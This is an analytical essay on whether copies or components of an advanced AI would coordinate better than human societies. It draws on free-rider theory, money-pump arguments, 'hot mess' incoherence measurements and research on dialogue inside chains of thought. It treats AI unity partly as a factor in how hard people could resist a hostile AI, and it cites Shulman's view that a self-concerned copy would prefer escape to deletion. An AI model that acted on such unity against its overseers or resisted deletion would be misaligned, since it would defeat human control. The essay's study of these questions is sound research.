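# Whether an advanced AI could coordinate its own parts better than human societies do

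## The claim and the human failures it is compared with

In the social sciences, coordination means fitting separate actions together so that a group gets a result its members could not get alone. Human groups coordinate through conversation, contracts, prices, laws and habit, but they often do it badly. Fishing fleets empty seas that they all depend on, and states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Since about 2010, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that an advanced AI would avoid most such failures. They argue that its parts, which might be thousands or millions of running copies or many specialised components, would share goals, memories and fast communication in a way that people do not. If they are right, a capable AI could act as one where humanity splits into factions. This affects how much such a system could achieve and how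 hard it would be for people to resist one that worked against them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two ways a group can miss an outcome that would be better for everybody. In a coordination problem, the members lack information. For example, two friends agree to meet at the cathedral, but one walks to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's. In a collective action problem, the members' interests conflict because each gains by holding back, though all of them lose if everybody does. A solution to one problem may not solve the other. A phone call would be enough for the two friends, who already want the same thing, but the owners of ten polluting factories could talk at length and still go on polluting.

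### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument about AI runs as follows.

1. Human groups fail to act together for reasons that one can identify: members free-ride, doubt one another, quarrel over the terms, hold different information, and hand power to people who use it for themselves.
2. The parts of an advanced AI would lack those reasons, because they would share goals, origins and memories and could communicate very fast.
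3. So a capable AI would act as one where humanity cannot.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, comes close to this form. He begins with the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explains why large groups of rational, selfish people struggle to achieve even the goals they share. Sotala then suggests that designers might build minds with no self-interest, particularly where many copies exist and losing one would not endanger the purpose of the whole. Such copies could share one goal system and cooperate perfectly, without any losses from defection or any effort to prevent it.

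The second premise is only that an AI "might" lack self-interest. Sotala notes that self-preservation is useful to almost any agent with a goal, since an agent has to continue existing to work towards it. Designers would therefore have to secure freedom from self-interest, and the premise holds only for systems in which they have done so. Even then, the conclusion does not follow, because removing the causes of human failure produces coordination only if nothing else prevents it, and software may fail in ways that human organizations never have.

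### What counts as a part

The word "part" covers very different things, and the argument is a lot stronger for some of them than for others.

At the smallest scale, a part is a process inside one neural network. A network is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set during training. To produce a single word, it runs many computations in parallel, some of which may process grammar while others retrieve a fact. Sotala uses the psychologists' term "mental module" for a piece of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Processes like these have no instructions of their own and no pay to protect, so most terms for human cooperation fit them poorly.

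A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. All copies of a model have identical weights, but their instructions and memories may differ. For example, a developer can set one copy to write a program and another to look for faults in it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past human level, that a computer can also duplicate a system's memory state, so that a new copy starts with everything the old one had experienced. Their memories then diverge as the two receive different inputs.

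An agent is a model that has tools and a task and can take many steps without a person. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two agents might run on the same model and still have conflicting instructions because their principals differ, as when a traveller's agent looks for a cheap room and a hotel's agent tries to sell that room at a high price. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents that together produce a financial report: one gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses the trend, and an orchestrating agent hands out the work and assembles the result. If one company runs all four for one customer, no party profits from doing less work than it should. If four companies rent the agents out, the parties have to negotiate and check how thorough the news search is, much as human contractors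 would.

### Why human groups fail

Free riding has the longest literature. David Hume described it in 1739–40, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others. Olson developed this observation into a general theory. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless somebody coerces them or offers them a separate reward for helping, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it.

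In a small game that illustrates the mechanism, ten people hold 10 units each, and each decides whether to put them into a common pot. A banker triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they contributed. If all ten contribute, the pot of 100 becomes 300 and each ends with 30. If nobody does, each keeps 10. If nine contribute and one holds back, the pot of 90 becomes 270 and everyone receives 27, but the one who held back also keeps the original 10 and ends with 37.

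| Number of others who contribute | A player who contributes ends with | A player who keeps the 10 units ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 22 |
| 9 | 30 | 37 |

In every row, a player ends up with 7 units more by holding back than by contributing, because a contribution of 10 becomes 30 in the pot and only 3 of that returns to the contributor. If *k* others contribute, a contributor ends with 3(*k* + 1) and a free rider with 10 + 3*k*, so the difference is always 7. Game theorists say that keeping the money dominates. But when one player free rides, the other nine lose 3 each, or 27 in all, so the group ends up 20 units poorer than under full cooperation. All ten players can reason the same way, so they can go from 30 each to 10 each without anyone making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes situations with this ranking of outcomes as many-player prisoner's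 dilemmas, and adds that free riding can also arise where holding back is better only in some circumstances.

Much of the failure to cooperate comes from the size of the group. If contributions are still tripled but only two people play, a contribution of 10 returns 15 to the person who makes it, so a purely selfish player contributes. With three players the contributor gets back exactly 10, with ten players 3, and with Hume's thousand 0.03. Real public goods do not all follow this formula, but Olson's account of labour unions fits the same pattern. Higher wages go to every worker in a trade, whether or not he joined the strike that won them. The earliest unions were small and local, and Olson found that the large national ones survived chiefly because they made membership compulsory.

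Olson thought that even unselfish people could fail to act together. A farmer who cared only about other farmers, he wrote, would still have no reason to cut his own output to raise the price, because his sacrifice would make no noticeable difference. He compared such a farmer to a man holding back a flood with a pail. This is a difficulty for arguments like Sotala's, which take Olson's theory and remove the selfishness. But Olson's reasoning treats an imperceptible effect as no effect. A farmer who added up a tiny fraction of a cent across every bushel sold in the country might get a sum worth the sacrifice. People seldom reason that way, but software could. The parts of an AI would therefore need both goodwill and a goal that counts small contributions at their full value.

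People who are willing to do their share may hold back because they doubt that others will do theirs. This can happen in the game if each player feels bad enough about exploiting nine contributors that the 37 units are worth only 29 to him. He then prefers to contribute and receive 30 if the other nine contribute, but if he expects nobody else to contribute, he still prefers keeping 10 to ending with 3. Universal contribution and universal refusal are then both stable, and which one the group reaches depends on what its members believe about one another. Human psychology makes the problem worse through what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a "sucker effect", an aversion to being exploited that is made up of fear of derision, shame and resentment. It can stop people from contributing even when contributing would benefit them.

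In 1651, Thomas Hobbes proposed a sovereign who punishes defectors so that everyone else can safely cooperate. Punishment works, but watching and deterring people uses up resources that a more trusting group could have spent on the shared good. Sotala expects identical minds to save those resources.

Hobbes's remedy also faces a bargaining problem. Everyone may prefer some sovereign to none, but different candidates favour different citizens, and a war over the choice can leave them with no state at all. Two firms that would both gain from a common technical standard can face the same problem. Suppose the first firm's design is worth 3 to the first firm and 2 to the second, the second firm's design is worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second, and separate designs are worth nothing to either. Both want agreement, but each has a reason to hold out for its own design and to exaggerate how well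 it could manage alone, which makes it hard to discover the least the other would accept. Even when the parties agree on terms, a deal may fail because one of them could take its share early and then break its word.

Groups that have settled all their conflicts of interest can still fail because nobody knows enough. A sales clerk may hear that customers dislike a product and an engineer may know how to fix it, but the manager who could bring them together has a hundred other messages to read. People exchange words slowly compared with how fast they think, so much of what each person works out never reaches anyone else. Genewein and colleagues attribute the structure of human organisations to this limit. Communication is too slow for a central office to gather all the information and make every decision, so organisations process information through many layers, each of which condenses what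 it passes on. Markets instead convey information through prices, so a buyer can learn from the price of copper that it has become scarce without learning why.

A group may appoint leaders, managers or inspectors to escape these difficulties, but the appointees know more about their own work than the members do and have different interests. Olson mentions organisations whose leaders have turned them to their own ends, and he cites the sociologist Max Weber on bodies that survive after losing their meaning because some official makes a living from them. Free riding makes the problem worse because monitoring leaders is itself a public good that most members leave to others, so a compact minority with a lot at stake can take over. Sotala considers this tendency for insiders to serve themselves, together with the loss of efficiency as organisations grow, possibly the largest shortcoming of organisations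 compared with digital minds.

### The human record, and which humans to compare with

A list of failures makes people look worse at cooperation than they are. Olson exempted small groups from his strongest conclusion, though he expected them to put in less effort than would be best for them. He also allowed that a large group made up of federated small groups can draw on their friendships and social pressure. Most people are also at least somewhat reluctant to cheat, and care what others think of them. Experiments cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that this motivation to cooperate weakens as groups grow, though that doesn't mean it disappears.

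The best-known evidence against a gloomy reading comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined resources, such as fisheries and pastures, that anyone in a community can use but that unrestricted use would destroy. The standard prediction was that users would ruin such a resource unless the state regulated it or somebody owned it. Ostrom documented communities that had avoided this without either, by governing the resource themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she found that success depended on particular conditions, such as reliable information, that other communities could reproduce. Her work refutes the assumption that groups of ordinary users cannot overcome the free-rider problem by themselves, though it does not dispute the structure of the problem.

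Companies and states coordinate millions of people who have never met. This requires salaries, audits, courts and meetings, and their costs help to limit how large a firm can grow. Even so, humans do coordinate at scale, for example to assemble a telephone from parts made on three continents. *Are corporations superintelligent*, a page on the introductory site AISafety.info, describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence, but superintelligent only in a limited sense.

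The claim that an AI would coordinate better than humans can mean different things, depending on which humans it is compared with. Sotala's argument models them as a crowd of selfish strangers, which is a low bar. A well-run company is a much higher one. The argument's conclusion compares the AI with humanity as a whole, which has no common government, contains many rival states, and is where human coordination is weakest.

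Genewein and colleagues use a much more demanding standard. They reserve the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually every kind of task. As an example of such a group, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. This example assumes the coordination that, according to the argument, human societies lack. A system could beat that group through speed, memory or better ideas, so we would learn little about free riding or mistrust from its success. An AI could also coordinate its parts far better than any parliament does and still fall short of ASI.

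### From "collective superintelligence" to the present claim

The idea that copied minds would cooperate is older than the AI systems to which people now apply it. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that among software emulations of human brains, evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He called such groups superorganisms. Sotala drew on this argument in 2012.

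The discussion's best-known term, "collective superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry reproduces the definition, which describes a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The definition sets a standard of performance and does not require the members to be copies or machines, or to agree about anything. Bostrom makes the claim about coordination separately, in the same chapter's list of advantages that software has over brains. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, two of these advantages are that duplication could give digital minds well-aligned goals and that some of them could share memories. The guide also notes that the collective route suits tasks that people can divide and work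 on in parallel, and that the parts have to spend effort communicating.

Recent versions apply the idea to language models. Tomašev and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, start from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. They list three advantages of digital agents over human collectives. The agents can communicate at very high bandwidth. They may be copies of a single base model, which reduces conflicting aims. A coordinating agent can in principle deal with every participant directly, without the layers of management that a human organisation needs.

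Genewein and colleagues repeat all three. They give the example of an AGI chief executive who could, almost literally, talk to every employee. They also describe a way of sharing experience that has no human equivalent. When a network learns from an experience, training computes a small correction to each of its weights. Copies of the same model can average these corrections, so each copy learns from the others' experiences. An employee learns much less from reading a colleague's notes. However, they caution that recordings of what another agent saw and did can be insufficient for learning how to make decisions.

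These two reports are not fully independent, since they come from the same company and share an author, Matija Franklin. Both argue from the properties of software, and neither compares the measured performance of an AI collective with that of a human one when listing these advantages.

The advantages address different human failures. High bandwidth helps with scattered information. Direct contact with every participant reduces the number of middle layers, where messages lose detail and officials pursue their own ends. Only shared origin addresses free riding and bargaining, and this assumes that minds with the same weights want the same things. Neither list includes a separate remedy for doubt about whether others will keep their word, although Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, has proposed that AI systems with different goals could merge those goals into one.

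Shared origin also helps coordination least when agents act for different principals. A traveller's agent and a hotel's agent can exchange messages at any speed and still disagree about the price of the room. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to cooperate closely and others to compete in markets, and warn of both collusion and coordination failures.

The argument is strongest for copies of one model, but their similarity may also be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues observe that human organisations gain both from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialists bring. Today's AI collectives often gain only from parallel work, because their specialists are frequently one general model under different instructions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical copies can become more than a faster version of one of them.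 These lists hardly treat the processes inside a single network as a coordination problem. They concern how copies of a whole model would work together, and rest on the assumption that the model's own parts already work toward the same ends.

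## How unified a single AI model is

If a single model has conflicting tendencies, every copy of it will have them too. Theorists have long argued over whether capable agents must be unified, and researchers have measured how consistently language models behave.

### The price of inconsistent preferences

The theoretical argument for unity is that inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an AI agent that rents computing power prefers server A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap a server for one it prefers. It starts with A and $100. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts each swap because it prefers the server on offer, and it ends up with server A and $97. Philosophers call this a money pump because the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money.

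No utility function fits these preferences. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Here A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. According to the argument, an agent that avoids such losses will come to have preferences that a single utility function can describe. Training, competition and the agent's own efforts to correct itself would all push it that way, so more capable systems should be more unified.

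An AI does face pressure to make its preferences consistent, but only where inconsistency is penalized. To exploit inconsistent preferences through a series of trades, someone has to offer the trades in the right order, and an agent that remembers the first two can refuse the third. Training a model on programming tasks puts little pressure on it to resolve conflicting preferences that never affect the programs it writes.

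### A committee that nobody can exploit

An agent can also lack a utility function without having circular preferences. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considers agents with a gap in their preferences. Such an agent won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or mushroom for pepperoni. It isn't indifferent between them, because even a small bonus wouldn't persuade it to switch. One can still number the options so that every trade the agent accepts leads to a higher number, but either pizza could be numbered above the other.

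Wentworth models this agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. Suppose a committee has two members who both give plain pizza a score of 1. The first gives pepperoni 3 and mushroom 2, while the second gives pepperoni 2 and mushroom 3. The committee will trade plain pizza for either of the others, but it will then refuse any further swap, because every swap would leave at least one member worse off. A trader therefore can't lead the committee through a series of trades that returns it to the same pizza with less money. At least one of those trades would make a member worse off, and that member would veto it.

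Financial markets work similarly, since every trader can refuse a deal. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later follow-up, explains that Wentworth originally asked what utility function the world's markets maximise. He answered that they may not have one, even if each trader does and nobody can exploit the market as a whole. He also argued that one can view any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a market or committee of this kind.

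An internally divided agent can therefore avoid guaranteed losses, but its members' vetoes can also make it miss guaranteed gains. Suppose one proposal would add 3 to the first member's score and take 1 from the second's, and another would do the reverse. If the committee votes on them separately, it rejects both, although passing both would raise each member's score by 2. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker expects competent participants to find such gains. The other, who speaks for Wentworth's position, replies that many real systems avoid money pumps but far fewer take every guaranteed gain. A committee that bundled the two proposals would act like a single agent that added up both scores. Its unity would then depend on how well its members bargain, which human groups already find difficult.

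Some philosophers doubt that an agent with gaps in its preferences can reliably avoid losses. Such an agent might have no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly damaged version of A. Because it finds either option acceptable in each case, it might swap A for B, then B for the damaged A, and end up worse off than it began. It could avoid this with a rule against accepting the damaged A once it has given up the intact one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to follow this rule when the second choice arrives, because the intact A is gone and nothing still available is better than the damaged one. Wentworth's committee avoids this loss by refusing the first swap, but only because it favours whatever it already has.

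### Whether the parts are agents

Gaps in an agent's preferences might come from missing information or too little time to compute an answer, so describing the agent as a committee doesn't show that it contains one. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made the stronger claim that intelligence is the product of many interacting processes, none of them intelligent alone.

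Efficiency is one argument for expecting an advanced AI to be made up of specialised processes. Designing circuits and predicting how people will react require different knowledge, and there are physical limits on how much information a system can bring together in one place. But something has to decide which process gets the most computing time. The circuit-design process might keep control long after its work has stopped being useful, much as an official can stay in office after his organisation has served its purpose. The other processes would need some way to take control from it, but each of them could also use that mechanism to stay in charge.

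Sceptics think this picture explains little about brains or AI. They point out that it's more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and they expect the components of AI agents built on language models to have different abilities but nothing much like separate goals. A biologist who uses a program to predict the shape of a protein hasn't become two agents. Similarly, an AI might have one planner that holds the goals and many narrow tools that hold none. The sceptics seem right that specialisation alone doesn't make a component an agent. Calling it one is useful only if that helps to predict something, for example that the component will work around decisions that go against it.

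### The "hot mess" hypothesis and its measurement

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, proposed nearly the opposite of the money-pump argument. His "hot mess theory" holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal. He supported it with a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

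According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein estimates that what an entity can achieve towards a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 10 that applies 30% of it coherently would therefore achieve less than one with a capability of 5 that applies 80%.

A survey of impressions is weak evidence about machines. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced the impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

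error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It runs from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. One system answers 11 half the time and 13 the other half, while another answers 9 half the time and 13 the other half.

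| Answers | Average | Bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 13 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.2 |
| 9 or 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 |

The two systems are equally wrong overall, but the first reliably overshoots, whereas the second can miss on either side.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. For multiple-choice questions, they adapted the formula to probabilities. For software, they recorded which automated tests each repair passed.

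Their most consistent result is that, on every kind of task, errors were more incoherent on questions that drew longer reasoning or more actions. All of these are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Difficulty could explain the result, since models think longer about harder questions, so the team divided the attempts at each question into those with more and those with less reasoning than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. By contrast, telling a model to use a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

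The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors at every difficulty level, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

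The team also trained very small networks (47,000 to 5 million weights) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

Averaging several independent answers reduces the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but leaves the bias unchanged. If the second system in the table averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1, its error from 5 to 2, and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. The researchers confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on groups of up to 32 answers. But averaging can't correct an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

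Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. That would not necessarily make AI less dangerous, and they warn that accidents can do serious harm.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

The LessWrong writer RobertM criticized both the measure and the conclusions in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*. His main complaint is that the measure is a fraction of a model's error, so it doesn't show how large the error is. A model that almost never fails could score close to 1, or almost entirely incoherent, if its few failures were scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. He also argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, for instance, error-incoherence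 fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions.

Members of the research team conceded part of this in the comments. One said that "cross-sample error-consistency" was a more exact name than "coherence", and the paper now uses "error-incoherence" throughout. They also apologised for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post and revised it. But they defended the findings, pointing out that incoherence clearly rose in two of their three comparisons by intelligence or size.

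That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the two clear cases are the survey of opinions and the very small networks, and only the mixed case measured working language models. The evidence counts against the expectation that scale alone makes language models' errors consistent, but it doesn't show that the models generally become less consistent as they grow.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a more technical objection to the result about length. It suggests that for many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument can make almost any answer plausible. Longer reasoning would then come with more scattered answers because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. Dividing the attempts at the median length doesn't rule this out. The correlation would still hold, and it would still matter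 to anyone who relies on long chains of reasoning, but it would be weak evidence about what goes on inside the model.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the pattern of incoherence and distinguishes three possible causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it could have found by asking one question, or consider everything relevant and still choose badly because its values are wrong. The post predicts that lost instructions account for most of the measured incoherence. It proposes testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears, but reports no results. If the prediction is right, much of the incoherence comes from failing to carry information from one stage of a task to the next rather than from a conflict over goals.

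Several commenters on RobertM's post thought that the two sides meant different things by "coherence". One agreed with the people in the survey that Google is less coherent today than when it had ten employees, in the sense that its parts work together less well than they could. But Google is also vastly more capable now, so an entity can waste a growing share of its potential and still get more done each year.

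Error-incoherence measures whether repeated runs go wrong in the same direction, so it also doesn't measure inner division directly. A die has no factions, yet its results vary from throw to throw, and a bitterly divided committee will vote the same way each time if its majority is stable. The study's main models came out in the first half of 2025, and published repeats on the much stronger systems of late 2026 are hard to find.

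### Disagreeing voices in one chain of thought

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at division within a model by examining the text that reasoning models write before they answer. The study compared such text from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems with the output of related models that had not received the same training in reasoning. Another language model counted four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, open conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them.

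The reasoning models did far more of this, even after the researchers controlled for text length. Question-and-answer exchanges appeared in about 35 percentage points more of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought than of its counterpart's. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge identified seven perspectives. One proposed stylish alternatives, and another objected when a proposal added an idea that was not in the original. To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

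They then tested whether the conversation helps. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. Weakening the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%. However, the intervention could have changed the conversation and the accuracy separately, without one affecting the other.

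A training experiment deals with this problem better. The researchers first trained some small models on worked solutions written as dialogues and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. They then trained the models on the puzzles. After 40 steps of training on the puzzles, the Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of them, against 28% for the one trained on monologues. For a Llama model, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. The review *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* notes that the two Qwen versions ended up almost equally accurate, so for that model dialogue mainly sped up learning.

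In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) conclude from this work, which two of them co-wrote, that intelligence is inherently social and that conflict within a model is a resource. They also write that the conversational structure causally accounts for the reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. The original study's statistical analysis supports a more modest claim. By the review's reading, social behaviours account for about 20% of the accuracy advantage.

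The text also does not show how many agents produced it. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether they observed a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion. The review raises the further possibility that the models have only learned to use patterns of speech that help with reasoning. In that case, the text would contain no more separate agents than a dialogue written by a single playwright.

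The voices lack most of what makes human committees fail. They write into one shared text, so none of them has information that the others can't read. They also have no separate rewards to protect, because training rewards the final answer regardless of which voice proposed it. In the experiments, accuracy rose with disagreement, whereas one would expect it to fall if the voices were factions getting in one another's way. The disagreement therefore looks much more like a way of checking work than a sign of conflicting goals.

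It is less clear that the method integrates what the voices contribute. Both conflict and reconciliation were more common in the finished models. But when the researchers rewarded a small model only for correct, properly formatted answers, conflict between perspectives increased during training while reconciliation hardly did. They take this to mean that the approaches compete rather than combine into an effective ensemble. The puzzles may be partly responsible, since the model can simply discard a failed attempt at arithmetic. Medical diagnosis would be a harder test, because two partial explanations may both be right.

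Internal debate doesn't guarantee consistent conclusions either. Hägele and colleagues counted how often the word "Wait", a common sign that a model is about to reconsider, appeared in Qwen3's reasoning relative to its length. The word's frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on the science questions. On the general-knowledge questions, more frequent use went with higher error-incoherence in models of every size they tested, possibly because the models were doubting answers they should have kept.

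## Whether copies of one model share a goal

Even if a single model were perfectly unified, copies of it might have different goals. The argument that they would share goals is that a model's weights determine how it responds to any input, so the weights must encode whatever it tends to pursue. Copies have identical weights, so by this argument they have identical goals and nothing to fight over.

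The last step of the argument is weak, because two copies can have the same goal, word for word, and still be opponents if the goal contains a word like "my". Two hungry dogs, for example, have much the same aim, and they fight because each wants the food for itself.

### Goals that name no one and goals that point to their holder

Suppose two copies share one computer, and each has a job that would occupy the computer all night. Copy 1's job is urgent and copy 2's is routine. In the table, an outcome scores 1 if it satisfies a copy's goal and 0 if it doesn't.

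| Outcome | "The urgent job gets done": copy 1 | "The urgent job gets done": copy 2 | "My job gets done": copy 1 | "My job gets done": copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1's job runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy 2's job runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two copies of one model share an objective if both have the goal "the urgent job gets done," because they rank the outcomes identically. If both instead have the goal "my job gets done," the wording is the same, but what would satisfy the goal depends on which copy holds it. Philosophers call the first kind of goal agent-neutral and the second agent-relative.

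A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson about minds copied from human brains. If all the copies believed that "the individual is paramount", they would share a value but be no more united. If they all put the group's needs above their own lives and took orders from the same leaders, they could be united while disagreeing about everything else. Identical weights therefore don't guarantee harmony. They aren't necessary for it either, because two unrelated models with the same objective have no conflict of interest.

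Language models probably have some goals that are the same for every copy and others that depend on which copy holds them. Every copy would share a concern that people should not come to harm. But developers also train models to do what their users ask, and each copy has its own user. The weights contain something like "help my user", and each copy's instructions determine who that user is.

### The public-goods game with a common objective

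In the public-goods game, ten selfish players contribute nothing because a player who contributes 10 units gets only 3 back. Suppose instead that the players are ten copies of one model, and each cares only about the total number of units the ten hold. They start with 100 units between them. Each contribution takes 10 units from one copy and returns 30 to the group, raising the total by 20. If *k* copies contribute, the group ends with 100 + 20*k* units, which is 100 if nobody contributes, 280 if nine do and 300 if all ten do.

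Each copy should now contribute regardless of what the others do. It has no reason to free-ride and doesn't need to trust the others, because even a lone contributor raises the total from 100 to 120. Group size no longer matters, because each contribution adds 20 however large the group is.

An imperfectly shared goal could be enough for the copies to cooperate, at least when contributing benefits the group as much as it does in the ten-player game. In that game a contributor loses 7 units, and the other nine players gain 27 between them. Suppose a copy values each unit another copy receives at some fraction *w* of a unit of its own. It will contribute if 27*w* is greater than 7, so *w* has to be above about 0.26. The threshold rises in larger groups but never passes one third.

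### Relatives, clones and copied minds

Biologists use an inequality of the same form. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton argued that a gene for helping relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relatives, and *r* is their relatedness, a measure of how likely they are to share the gene by descent. If the units in the game were offspring, *c* would be 7 and *b* would be 27. Natural selection would then favour contributing among full siblings (*r* = 1/2, *rb* = 13.5) but not among first cousins (*r* = 1/8, *rb* ≈ 3.4). For clones *r* is 1, so a gene for helping can spread whenever *b* > *c*.

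Some clones do make extreme sacrifices. The cells of an animal's body descend from one fertilised egg, and most of them, such as skin and nerve cells, leave no descendants outside that body. Some aphids reproduce by cloning, and their colonies include sterile soldiers that die defending the rest. Conflict returns when group members are less closely related. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so many of her workers are only half-sisters. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs, so some of the hive's order comes from policing.

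However, Hamilton's rule predicts which genes will spread, not what an animal will want. Human identical twins have an *r* of 1, yet each feels only his own hunger and may well want the larger share of the food. Identical weights likewise don't settle what a model's copies will want. The cells of a body cooperate because natural selection has acted on bodies for hundreds of millions of years. Language models have not undergone comparable selection for how they treat their own copies, although developers could train them for it.

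Shulman, who wrote about software emulations of human brains, did not assume that identical minds would share a goal. He expected a "self-concerned" emulation to prefer escape to deletion even if another copy could replace it. The abstract of his 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compares software superorganisms to social insects, but his paper from the same year says they could originate from people who are already willing to be deleted. Some people believe they would survive as a copy. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts death for a country. Groups with such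 members could replace a tired worker with a fresh copy of it at its most productive, so they would get more work out of the same computers and could outbid everyone else for them.

Shulman also described how a holder-relative goal could produce a common one. Suppose an emulation, A, cares only about its own future selves and is about to split into B and C. If A cares equally about both, it has a reason to change its successors so that each of them also cares equally about both, since that would best serve A's wishes.

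The copies' goals might still diverge as they had different experiences. Shulman's remedy was to have each copy agree to be deleted after a short period of work, and to replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Today's language models already work somewhat like this, since a new session usually starts from the same weights with little or no memory of earlier ones. But replacing copies doesn't help if the new ones are given conflicting instructions at the start.

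Hanson thought that an organisation that allowed only brief copies of a single mind would lose much of what copies learn by adapting to different tasks, because there may be no easy way to merge that learning into one mind. The mind that was best on average might also be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Neural networks may avoid some of this loss, because their copies can average the corrections that each one learns.

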